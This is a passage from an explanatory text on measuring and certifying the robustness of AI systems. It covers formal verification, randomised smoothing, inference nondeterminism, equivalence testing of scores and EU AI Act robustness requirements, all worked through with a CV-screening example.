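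What the result means depends on what counts as one draw. If the company picks a random CV and a random change each time and sees no flip, it has shown that fewer than 0.1% of such pairs flip. The average score can't move by more than the share of flips, so the result also supports an average-case claim with a tolerance of 0.001. But in the probabilistic version above, a failure is a change that moves the total score by more than m. To test 3,000 changes for such failures, the company has to run all 500 CVs under each change, which takes 1.5 million runs.

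Neither test rules out a rare failure. If one perturbation in 100,000 breaks the system, 3,000 random draws will miss it 97% of the time. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million takes about three million random draws without a failure.

### How much does the nearest failure matter?

Many robustness scores measure the smallest change to an input that changes the model's prediction. *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) argues that this is a poor measure of resistance to random disturbance. The paper defines robustness for each input as the probability that the prediction stays the same under the noise, measurement errors and processing errors that occur in the application.

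One case can be further from its nearest failure than another and still fail more often. Suppose the error in a measurement follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the first case, the answer changes if the error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. In the second, it changes if the error is greater than 1.2 in either direction, which happens 23% of the time. The second case fails more often, despite its larger margin, because both positive and negative errors can change the answer.

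The direction of a change also matters, because noise may be large in one feature and tiny in another. Two inputs can therefore be equally far from a failure and still differ in how likely they are to reach it. Scher and Trügler also reject measuring how probable the nearest failure is, because that still ignores all the other failures around the input. They consider adversarial examples insufficient, but not useless. In tests on flower measurements and ionosphere data, they drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test case. The two measures gave partly different rankings of the cases, and for the flowers the result also depended on the shape of the assumed noise.

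They also say that sampling works only for inputs with few dimensions, because the space around an input becomes too large to explore. That is true when searching for every failure, but too pessimistic when estimating a probability, because the formula for p depends on the number of draws and not on the number of dimensions. For CVs, the harder problem is finding a distribution that resembles what applicants do.

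The worst inputs still matter because a system that is used often will probably receive some of them, and the resulting errors can do serious harm. A power grid agent that advises an operator every five minutes makes 105,120 recommendations a year. If one in 100,000 leads to a blackout, that is about one blackout a year, which no grid operator would accept just because the average recommendation was good. At the same error rate, a screening service with ten million applicants would make 100 errors, each of which might lose someone an interview. Scher and Trügler acknowledge that the disturbances in practice may differ from the ones the tester modelled, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from a distribution. Their argument is therefore sound for estimating how often ordinary noise will change an answer, but it doesn't justify ignoring rare failures when a single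 one can do serious damage.

### Bound propagation

Some methods can prove that no change within a given distance alters the answer, without trying each one. Bound propagation does this by carrying a range of inputs through a neural network. Consider a tiny network that decides from a single number, x, the applicant's years of experience:

a = max(0, 3x − 2)

b = max(0, 2x − 2)

y = a − b − 1

The model recommends an interview if y is above zero. The CV gives five years, and the company wants to know whether any value between 4 and 6 could change the recommendation. The verifier calculates the lowest and highest possible values of a and b, then combines them into a range for y.

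| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 10 to 16 | 6 to 10 | −1 to 9 |
| 4 to 5 | 10 to 13 | 6 to 8 | 1 to 6 |
| 5 to 6 | 13 to 16 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 7 |

The first row is inconclusive because the range of y includes negative values, but no real applicant produces them. The lowest y combines the smallest a, which requires x = 4, with the largest b, which requires x = 6. Splitting the range of x in two reduces this error, and both halves give only positive values of y. This proves that the recommendation is the same for every x from 4 to 6, including fractions that nobody tested.

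For an image, the input range is a box in which each pixel may vary by up to ε. Modern verifiers split the problem as in the table, which is called branch and bound. They also bound each unit by linear functions of the inputs instead of two fixed numbers, so that terms that depend on the same input can cancel. In the example, a − b − 1 simplifies to x − 1, which gives the exact range of 3 to 5 without splitting. Real networks rarely simplify this well, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of splits.

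### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no access to the network's internals, only the ability to run it many times.

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the system on all the copies and take the most common answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a value p that the true probability of the winning answer exceeds with high confidence.
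4. If p is above one half, certify that the winner stays the same for every input within an L2 distance of σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A standard normal variable is below 2.326 with probability 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is:

0.25 × 2.326 ≈ 0.58

For a 10,000-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, a Euclidean (L2) limit of 0.58 allows a change of 0.58 in one pixel, or of 0.0058 in all of them.

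The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the input by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r, and the probability of the winning answer can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, this lower bound is 87% for r = 0.3. It falls to 50%, where another answer could win, when r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if 3,000 copies all vote the same way, the zero-failure bound supports only p ≈ 0.999, which gives a radius of about 0.77. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but the added noise makes the copies harder to classify, which tends to lower p and the accuracy of the vote.

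### What a certificate covers

Bound propagation gives a proof about the network itself, while smoothing gives a guarantee about the voting system built around the network, and only at the chosen level of confidence. Both usually guarantee that the answer, right or wrong, stays the same near one input. They don't guarantee that a score stays the same when the context changes, for example because of a new PDF reader or a missing hiring rule.

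Certificates for single inputs can still give a lower bound on the score. If the company certifies the system's correct answers on 400 of the 500 CVs, the separate worst-case score on all 500 can't fall below 0.80. This bound holds only for those 500 CVs, and each new applicant's CV needs its own certificate.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. One classified 83.5% of 10,000 small photographs correctly. When each pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, a verifier proved that the answer would stay correct for 66.0% of the photographs and ran out of time on 6.6%. The separate worst-case score is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6%. Even 72.6% is almost 11 points below the original score, so a claim of worst-case robustness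 with m = 0.03 is false for this network.

### How far verification reaches

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Each question consisted of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

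The 94% is not a success rate for practical systems, since almost a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. But size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. It proved 61.5% of 200 properties of vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Transformers, the design behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than those in older image networks.

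Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that marked every property as proved would also score 100%. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

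Rounding is another limitation. Many verifiers produce proofs for exact arithmetic, but computers round, and how they round depends on the software and hardware. The organisers fixed the software version for checking counterexamples because borderline cases can give different results in other versions. A proof about a network may therefore not hold after even a small change in the software or hardware that runs it.

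The sentence classifiers come closest to the screening example. Their designers generated typing errors and paraphrases for each sentence and turned the results into embeddings with a language model. They then drew the smallest box around those embeddings and asked whether a small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a paraphrase the designers didn't generate may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produced the embeddings.

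### Certifying language models

Proofs about whole language models are still at an early stage. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) analyse each layer separately because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They also found that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of sentences when they replaced one word with a synonym. Such tests give only a lower bound on a model's fragility, since a more thorough search might find more failures.

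Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from input to output. They allowed small changes to the embeddings of all the input tokens in 50 samples. In 45 samples, their bounds showed that the predicted token stayed ahead of the other tokens among the 20 most likely. They could certify only 20 samples when they compared the predicted token with the full vocabulary of about 50,000. The bounds are not strict proofs, because they rely partly on an error estimate from random sampling, which the researchers doubled for safety. An extensive search found no counterexamples.

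The permitted changes were also only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token, so the certified region contains no other text. The certification shows that the prediction is stable under slight numerical changes, but not that it would stay the same if one word were replaced with a synonym. GPT-2's predictions often change after such a replacement.

Longer text can weaken the bounds further. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured how much one token, at different distances, could change without altering a document's classification. Simple interval bounds collapsed as the distance grew on two older kinds of recurrent network, but not on the newer Mamba design or a related model. Verification therefore depends on the architecture as well as the size of the change.

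Much of the recent work makes statistical claims instead. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) states that existing formal methods do not readily apply to these models, and bounds the probability of a harmful output. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) certifies performance under everyday perturbations, but only for certain tasks and "to a limited extent". Correcting the bias that perturbations introduce raised the share of certified examples, though the guarantees remained conservative. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to language models.

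*BEAVER* (2025) combines proof and sampling. It draws 300 prompts per task, calculates guaranteed bounds for each, and uses the results to make a statistical claim about the distribution the prompts came from. For one set of adversarial prompts about privacy, it showed with 95% confidence that at least 42% were risky for each of five models. It counted prompts it couldn't settle as safe, so the true share may be higher. The same approach could certify that a model is fragile under paraphrasing, which is often easier than certifying that it is robust.

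### Choosing a version

Average-case robustness suits a user who cares about totals and can tolerate individual errors, such as a recruiter estimating how many recommendations staff will have to correct each month. It is a poor basis for promises to applicants, because one applicant's gain doesn't make up for another's loss.

Probabilistic robustness fits better where each failure matters but a known, low rate is acceptable. The company could promise that at most 1% of ordinary rewordings change a recommendation, provided that it samples the rewordings from real applications and keeps checking that new applications still resemble the ones it sampled.

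For changes that reach every applicant at once, the company can list the possible changes, such as five versions of the PDF software, and test them all before release. The test establishes worst-case robustness for the listed changes and the CVs tested. The separate worst case is the right standard when someone may search for a failure or one failure could be disastrous. Proving whether a network meets this standard is now practical for some small networks. For example, several tools settled all 186 questions about a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

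No one can currently prove that a large language model meets that standard, but the company can rely on the model less. The paper on the sentence classifiers suggests using small verified networks as filters for larger systems. In the screening agent, ordinary code could check a work permit number against the official register, so that no rewording of the CV affects that check. The language model would then handle only the parts of the decision where a low failure rate is good enough.

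## When two scores are approximately equal

To show that a change lowers the system's score by only a few points, the company has to measure the drop. But the score can also move by a few points when nothing has changed, so a tolerance is of little use until a test can distinguish a drop caused by the change from this ordinary variation.

### Why identical runs differ

Part of this variation is deliberate. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and usually draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same answer every time.

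In practice the answers still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He, 2025) describes a test in which the AI company sent the model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

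Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,230 + 4) + 4 gives 1,230, because each sum rounds back down, while 1,230 + (4 + 4) gives 1,240. Running a language model involves a great many such sums. If the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues a different text.

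The order of addition varies mainly because the number of requests in a batch varies. A server processes many users' requests together, and its kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics chip, divide up their sums according to how many requests there are. The server would return the same answers to the same set of requests, but no user controls what others send. Another common explanation is that the chip's processing cores finish at random times, but Thinking Machines found this incomplete. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result, and nothing in the normal running of a language model requires the cores to add in random order.

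The remedy is to write kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The first version increased the time for 1,000 requests to a smaller model from 26 to 55 seconds, and an improved kernel reduced it to 42 seconds.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce that slowdown. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Detent keeps more of the fast kernels and holds constant the values that decide which kernel the server uses, which takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text quickly and then verifies it. New code can also bring the problem back. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, checked 83 kernels and similar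 programs written by AI agents and found 19 whose results depended on the batch. For models that generate images, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) identifies no tested remedy.

These remedies work only while the hardware and software stay the same, as *DiFR* (2025) points out. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With the usual 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across these combinations, compared with almost none with 32-bit numbers. They therefore propose storing a model in 16 bits but calculating in 32.

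Running a model on a different chip changes its operating context, and strictly speaking so does a heavier load on the server. But a company that rents its model from another firm can neither see nor control that load, so it has to treat the effects of load as run-to-run variation.

### How much the score moves by itself

In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 test questions, then repeated the run with exactly the same command. They also changed the serving software, the number of chips and the type of chip, which in theory should not affect the answers. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build websites, happened to include two sets of first attempts made under identical conditions.

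| What differed between the two runs | Results that changed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | Kübler and colleagues |
| Serving software or chips | 2.4–2.8% | Kübler and colleagues |
| Load on the server | 2.5% | Xin and colleagues |
| Nothing (web-building agent) | 11.5% | *WatchPoint* |

All these runs used temperature 0. The reformatting changed 10% of the screening system's answers, which is far more than a rerun changes for Llama but less than a rerun changes for the web-building agent. The company can therefore conclude little from a flip rate until it knows how many answers flip when nothing is changed.

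Total scores move less, because gains and losses cancel. Llama's accuracy never changed by more than 0.14 points in these comparisons, but agents' scores vary more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on 500 real software problems with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature 0, one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Its runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. If the tolerance were 3 points, two single runs of an agent like this could fail the comparison even though nothing had changed between them.

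The screening company can separate the layout's effect from this noise by running each version several times. Its three runs on the original CVs gave 450, 446 and 453 right answers, a standard deviation of 3.5 cases. Two single runs will typically differ by about 5 cases (3.5 × √2), so a drop of 10 is suspicious but not conclusive. If the company runs each layout five times and compares the averages, the noise in the difference falls to about 2.2 cases, and an average drop of 10 would be hard to attribute to chance. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well models operate particle physics software, used five repeats in this way and found that the way models had to write their commands had a real effect on scores, but that models one or two tasks apart could not be ranked.

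Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeated runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, the variance of a single answer is 1/4, and enough repeats remove the random part, which is 1/6, leaving 1/12. At temperature 0, the chance of being right on each question becomes 0 or 1. The variance is still 1/4, but repeats can't reduce it. The lower temperature also changes the system under test, so the result may not apply to the system that applicants will meet.

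### "No significant difference"

Repeated runs on the same 500 CVs show how the new layout affects those CVs. The company wants to make a promise about future applicants, so it also has to allow for the chance that another 500 CVs would have given a different result.

Both layouts were tried on the same CVs, so the right calculation is a paired one, based on how each case changed. With 30 losses and 20 gains, 10% of cases flipped and the score fell by 0.02. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of CVs to another, is:

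√((0.10 − 0.02²) / 500) = 0.0141, or 1.41 points

An ordinary significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that there is no difference. Here the drop is 2.0/1.41 = 1.42 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. If the layout had no effect on average, a difference at least this large would occur about 16% of the time. The difference is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level.

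A result of "no significant difference" does not show that the scores are equal. If the company had tested only 50 CVs, with three losses and two gains, the drop would again be 2 points, but the p-value would be about 0.65 and the data would also fit a true drop of 9 points. The less a company tests, the more likely it is to find no significant difference, so a provider who treats that result as proof of robustness has a reason to test as little as possible.

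The opposite mistake is to treat a statistically significant drop as an important one. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, one way of compressing Llama's working memory lowered its score by 0.79 points. With 25,000 questions, the drop was highly significant, but the 90% interval for the loss was only about 0.5 to 1.1 points, so a user who tolerates a loss of 2 points could accept it. Kübler and colleagues criticise fixed limits such as 2 points for ignoring sampling error and missing real losses like this one. That is a good objection if the developer has promised no loss at all, but a promise to lose at most 2 points has to be tested against that limit, with sampling error taken into account.

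### Equivalence and non-inferiority

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the true difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and the system passes only if the data make that implausible. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes this as shifting the burden of proof.

The standard procedure is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One must rule out a drop of m or more, and the other a rise of m or more. This is the same as calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that it lies entirely between −m and +m. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, which matches the level of each test. The two error rates don't sum to 10% because the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

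For the reformatted CVs, the 90% interval is:

−2.0 ± 1.645 × 1.41 = −4.3 to +0.3 points

| Claim | Calculation | p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scores differ | 2.0 / 1.41 = 1.42 | 0.16 | Not shown |
| They differ by less than 5 points | (5 − 2.0) / 1.41 = 2.13 | 0.02 | Shown |
| They differ by less than 3 points | (3 − 2.0) / 1.41 = 0.71 | 0.24 | Not shown |

The last two rows show only the test against a drop, which is the harder one to pass here. The system passes with a tolerance of 5 points but fails with a tolerance of 3, even though the measured drop was only 2. A sample of 500 CVs is too small to rule out a drop of more than 3 points among applicants in general. It also doesn't show that the drop is larger than 3 points, which would require the whole interval to lie below −3.

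A non-inferiority test uses only the lower end of the interval, so it tests for drops in score but not rises. It corresponds to the one-sided version of the definition and leads to the same conclusions in this example.

If the company had ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate groups of applicants, the standard error would have been 1.98 points and the interval −5.3 to +1.3, so the system would have failed even with a margin of 5 points.

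Providers rarely run such tests. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, none of which stated a tolerance in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons from public test records and applied a tolerance of 2 points. Among the older comparisons, mostly of volunteers' versions of models from 2023, 5% showed equivalence and 27% showed a difference. Among the newer comparisons, from one company, 17% showed equivalence and 6% showed a difference. The rest, about 70% of the older group and 78% of the newer group, had too few questions to show either.

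### How many cases the company needs

The number of cases for a non-inferiority test follows from the flip rate and the tolerance:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / m²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of passing a system whose true drop is exactly m, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, so a system with no true drop passes 80% of the time.

| Tolerance | Cases needed if 10% flip | Cases needed if 3% flip |
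|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 248 | 75 |
| 3 points | 687 | 207 |
| 2 points | 1,546 | 464 |
| 1 point | 6,183 | 1,855 |

At a flip rate of 10%, about 250 CVs are enough for a tolerance of 5 points, but a tolerance of 1 point requires about 6,200, because dividing the tolerance by five multiplies the number of CVs needed by 25.

Singh also uses this formula for two-sided equivalence, where it is too optimistic. If there is no true difference, the test would fail to rule out a difference at the lower limit 20% of the time and at the upper limit another 20%, leaving 60% power. For 80% power to show equivalence, the company needs about 340 CVs with a 5-point margin and 8,600 with a 1-point margin.

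The formula also assumes that there is no true drop. If there is one, m in the formula becomes m minus the drop. For example, if the new layout's true effect is to lower the score by 2 points, showing that the drop is less than 3 points takes about 6,200 CVs, as many as for a tolerance of 1 point and no drop.

The more answers flip, the more questions are needed to show that the total score is stable. The difficulty of the questions doesn't appear in the formula. Singh calculates that, for a tolerance of 2 points, a typical compressed model needs 2,164 questions from MMLU but only 749 from the harder GPQA, because fewer answers flip on GPQA.

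More runs can replace some of the extra cases, but not all of them. In Miller's analysis, the variance of the measured difference is:

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

K is the number of runs per case. σ_A² and σ_B² are the run-to-run variation under the two conditions, averaged over cases, and ω² measures how much the true effect differs from case to case. Repeats reduce only the σ terms. In the screening example, the three terms add up to about 0.10 for a single run. Based on the runs with 450, 446 and 453 right answers, σ_A² is about 0.025, so if the new layout is equally noisy, half of the 0.10 is run-to-run variation. Five runs per CV would lower the standard error from 1.41 to 1.10 points, and an unlimited number would lower it to 1.00. If the average drop stayed at 2 points, the interval would still reach down to −3.6 with unlimited runs, so the system would fail the 3-point test however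 many times these 500 CVs were rerun.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this limit for 16 models. Each model attempted 99 programming problems five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model succeeded every time or failed every time on 80% of the problems, so unlimited repeats would narrow the interval around its score by at most 23%. The paper recommends two or three trial runs to measure the noise and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. Its figures are for single scores at a low temperature. A paired comparison cancels out much of the difference in difficulty between cases, so noise makes up a larger share of the variance and repeats can help more. In the screening example, repeats could narrow the interval by 29%.

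### Related cases

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. They may not be if the 500 applications are for 100 vacancies, with five applicants for each. A new layout that hides the one qualification a vacancy depends on may affect all five applicants together, which would give the company less information than 500 independent cases.

Miller proposes clustered standard errors, which include the correlations between cases in the same group. In tests with Anthropic's models on DROP, a set of 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. When the groups are of equal size k and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With five applicants per vacancy and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The standard error for the CVs rises from 1.41 to 2.44 points and the interval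 widens to −6.0 to +2.0, so the system no longer passes even at 5 points.

Repeated runs on the same item also form a group, so five runs on 500 CVs do not give 2,500 independent results. Zhou and colleagues found that treating repeated runs as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about the same fixed problems, it made them about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted differences in difficulty as noise. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now does the paired and clustered calculations automatically.

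### Many changes at once

With twenty templates, the company can draw three different conclusions, and each requires its own treatment of chance.

The company can claim that the system stays within the tolerance on all twenty templates only if the system passes the equivalence test on each one. The usual correction for multiple tests is unnecessary here, because if the system truly exceeds the tolerance on even one template, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all twenty. However, requiring every test to pass makes a good system more likely to fail. With 80% power per template and independent results, a system with no true drop on any template would pass all twenty only about 1% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the company needs 98.9% power on each template, which for non-inferiority at 5 points takes about 620 CVs instead of 250.

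To find out which templates do damage, the company would run twenty ordinary significance tests. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if no template has any effect, so the company needs a stricter standard. The simplest is to divide 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for each. The same caution applies if the company advertises only the templates that passed, since on average one in twenty bad templates would pass by luck.

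The lowest score also exaggerates how much its template hurts accuracy. If twenty templates had no true effect on accuracy but each flipped 10% of the answers, the lowest score would still be about 2.6 points below the baseline on average, by chance alone. The reported gap between a model's best and worst prompts includes some of this chance difference unless the study corrects for it.

The third possible conclusion is that the new templates lower the score in general. Kübler and colleagues compare three ways of combining the evidence from several tests. Adding up all the losses and gains works best when every test shows a similar drop. When only one test is affected, the best method is to take the most striking drop and calculate how often chance would produce one that large. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, falls between the two.

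### Choosing the tolerance

The company has to choose m itself, because none of these calculations determines it and the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. It can base the choice on the harm extra errors cause, how well people perform the task, or how well other systems perform it.

The most direct way to decide whether two scores are approximately equal is to consider the harm the difference would cause. A service that handles 100,000 applications a year makes 1,000 more wrong recommendations for every percentage point its score falls, and the company can consider how many of these it could justify. That number depends on what happens after a recommendation is made. Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it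 works on its own. They also point to aviation, where the US regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Setting a tolerance is difficult because someone has to judge how serious each error is. In hiring, a wrong rejection loses the applicant a job and a wrong invitation wastes an hour of the recruiter's time, but the company that sets the tolerance bears neither loss. Strict targets can also be impossible to check. One industrial standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and confirming that by random testing takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

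Human performance gives a more concrete number for the tolerance. If two experienced recruiters disagree about 8% of applications, a change of 1 or 2 points in the system's score may seem unimportant. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* used this argument, among others, to set a tolerance of 3 points on a 100-point scale, less than the typical disagreement between human annotators. But people may disagree because they do the task badly, and the worse they do it, the more drift this tolerance allows. Recruiters' errors also vary from person to person, so an applicant whom one recruiter overlooks may succeed with another, while a system that misreads a template does so for every employer that uses the system.

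Human performance can also set a limit on the error itself. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), an AI marker that had the model solutions was very stable, with an average error between 0.110 and 0.112 at two temperature settings. Human markers differed from one another by 0.051. A tolerance based on stability alone would have accepted the AI marker, even though its error was more than twice the difference between human markers.

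The third basis is the state of the art. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) set a tolerance of 5 points for differences within a group of eight models, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points. A tolerance based on existing systems is achievable and easy to justify to a buyer who is choosing between products. But it doesn't show that the loss is acceptable. If every screening system loses 6 points when CVs contain typing errors, they all pass with a tolerance of 6 points. The tolerance also changes whenever a better system appears.

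Harm is the best starting point for the screening company, because only harm relates to what happens to applicants. The other two are useful checks on whether the resulting tolerance is reasonable and achievable. The number of available CVs should not determine the tolerance. With 500 CVs and a flip rate of 10%, a system with no true drop would meet a tolerance of 3.5 points 80% of the time, and would meet a smaller one less often.

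Whatever the tolerance is based on, the company has to fix it before the test, because almost any result would pass if the tolerance were wide enough. After seeing an interval of −4.3 to +0.3, it could set the tolerance at 4.5 points and claim equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest tolerance that each of its results would have met, but uses these figures only to show which effects the data rule out, not to prove equivalence. The choice of tolerance can easily change the verdict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models and found five pairs equivalent at a tolerance of 0.02 on its error measure, and all ten at 0.03.

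It is easy to mistake a measured result for a tolerance, as Singh did in his own audit. For a time, he used the largest difference each source had reported as that source's tolerance, and he published that four claims rested on too few test questions. He later withdrew that figure because the differences were measured results, not limits that anyone had set. With the 2-point tolerance he had registered beforehand, one claim rested on too few questions.

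The scoring rule also has to be fixed in advance. Singh raised one model's score on school mathematics problems from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the screening company had committed to a tolerance of 3 points and the existing scoring rule, it would now have to either collect more CVs or report a change of −2.0 points, with an interval of −4.3 to +0.3, and not call the system robust at that tolerance.

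## What the EU AI Act requires

The screening company now has a tolerance and a way to test against it, but passing its own test doesn't make the system lawful, because the AI Act's rules on robustness overlap only partly with the definition of operational robustness. Article 15 is the main rule, and two recitals help to interpret it. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the reasons for it. Nolte and colleagues point out that recitals aren't strictly binding, so they can clarify an article but can't override it.

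### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1, in the text on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The screening company must therefore consider how much a wrong recommendation matters in hiring and how well comparable systems handle varied CVs.

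The Act doesn't define "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues note that it could mean only the period of use, or everything from design to withdrawal. In practice the difference is small, because Article 2(8) exempts systems from these requirements during development, unless the provider tests them in real-world conditions. The company still has to plan for consistent performance while it builds the system, because the requirement applies once real applicants are involved.

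Paragraph 2 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. It places no duty on the company. Tamponi and colleagues read it as an acknowledgement that such methods are still lacking. Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

Under the robustness requirement in paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. One option is redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. For example, the company could keep a second copy of the certificate register. If each copy is down 1% of the time and the outages are independent, both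 are down at once only 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. If both copies run on the same server, a server failure takes down both, so the second copy adds little.

Paragraph 4 also covers systems that continue to learn after release, whose biased outputs may influence their later inputs. Suppose the screening system learns from how well the people it recommended do in their jobs. In the original test, it wrongly rejected ten of the 100 suitable applicants. Nobody hires those ten, so the system gets no data showing that it was wrong about them, and its next version may reject similar applicants. Nolte and colleagues add that a system that no longer learns can also change its own inputs. In hiring, applicants might start writing their CVs to suit it. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention this case, but the resulting loss of accuracy could still breach paragraph 1.

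*Recital 75* describes the resilience as protection against "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from limitations in the system or its environment, and adds "unexpected situations" to the list of causes. It gives the example of a mechanism that lets the system "safely interrupt its operation" when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, including through inputs designed to cause a mistake.

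### Thresholds, instructions and monitoring

Article 9 requires a risk management system that includes testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the tests must ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". Paragraph 8 requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before putting it on the market. The provider can choose the thresholds but must do so before seeing the results.

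A promise that at most 1% of ordinary rewordings will change a recommendation is clearly a probabilistic threshold. The paragraph does not prevent a provider from also making a worst-case promise that covers every permitted change, although such a promise is not a probabilistic threshold.

Article 13 sets out what the provider must tell deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as an employer that buys the screening tool. The instructions must state the expected level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. If the provider knows that its system falls from 90% to 88% when two-column CVs are reformatted into one column, it should tell employers, even if the drop is within its tolerance.

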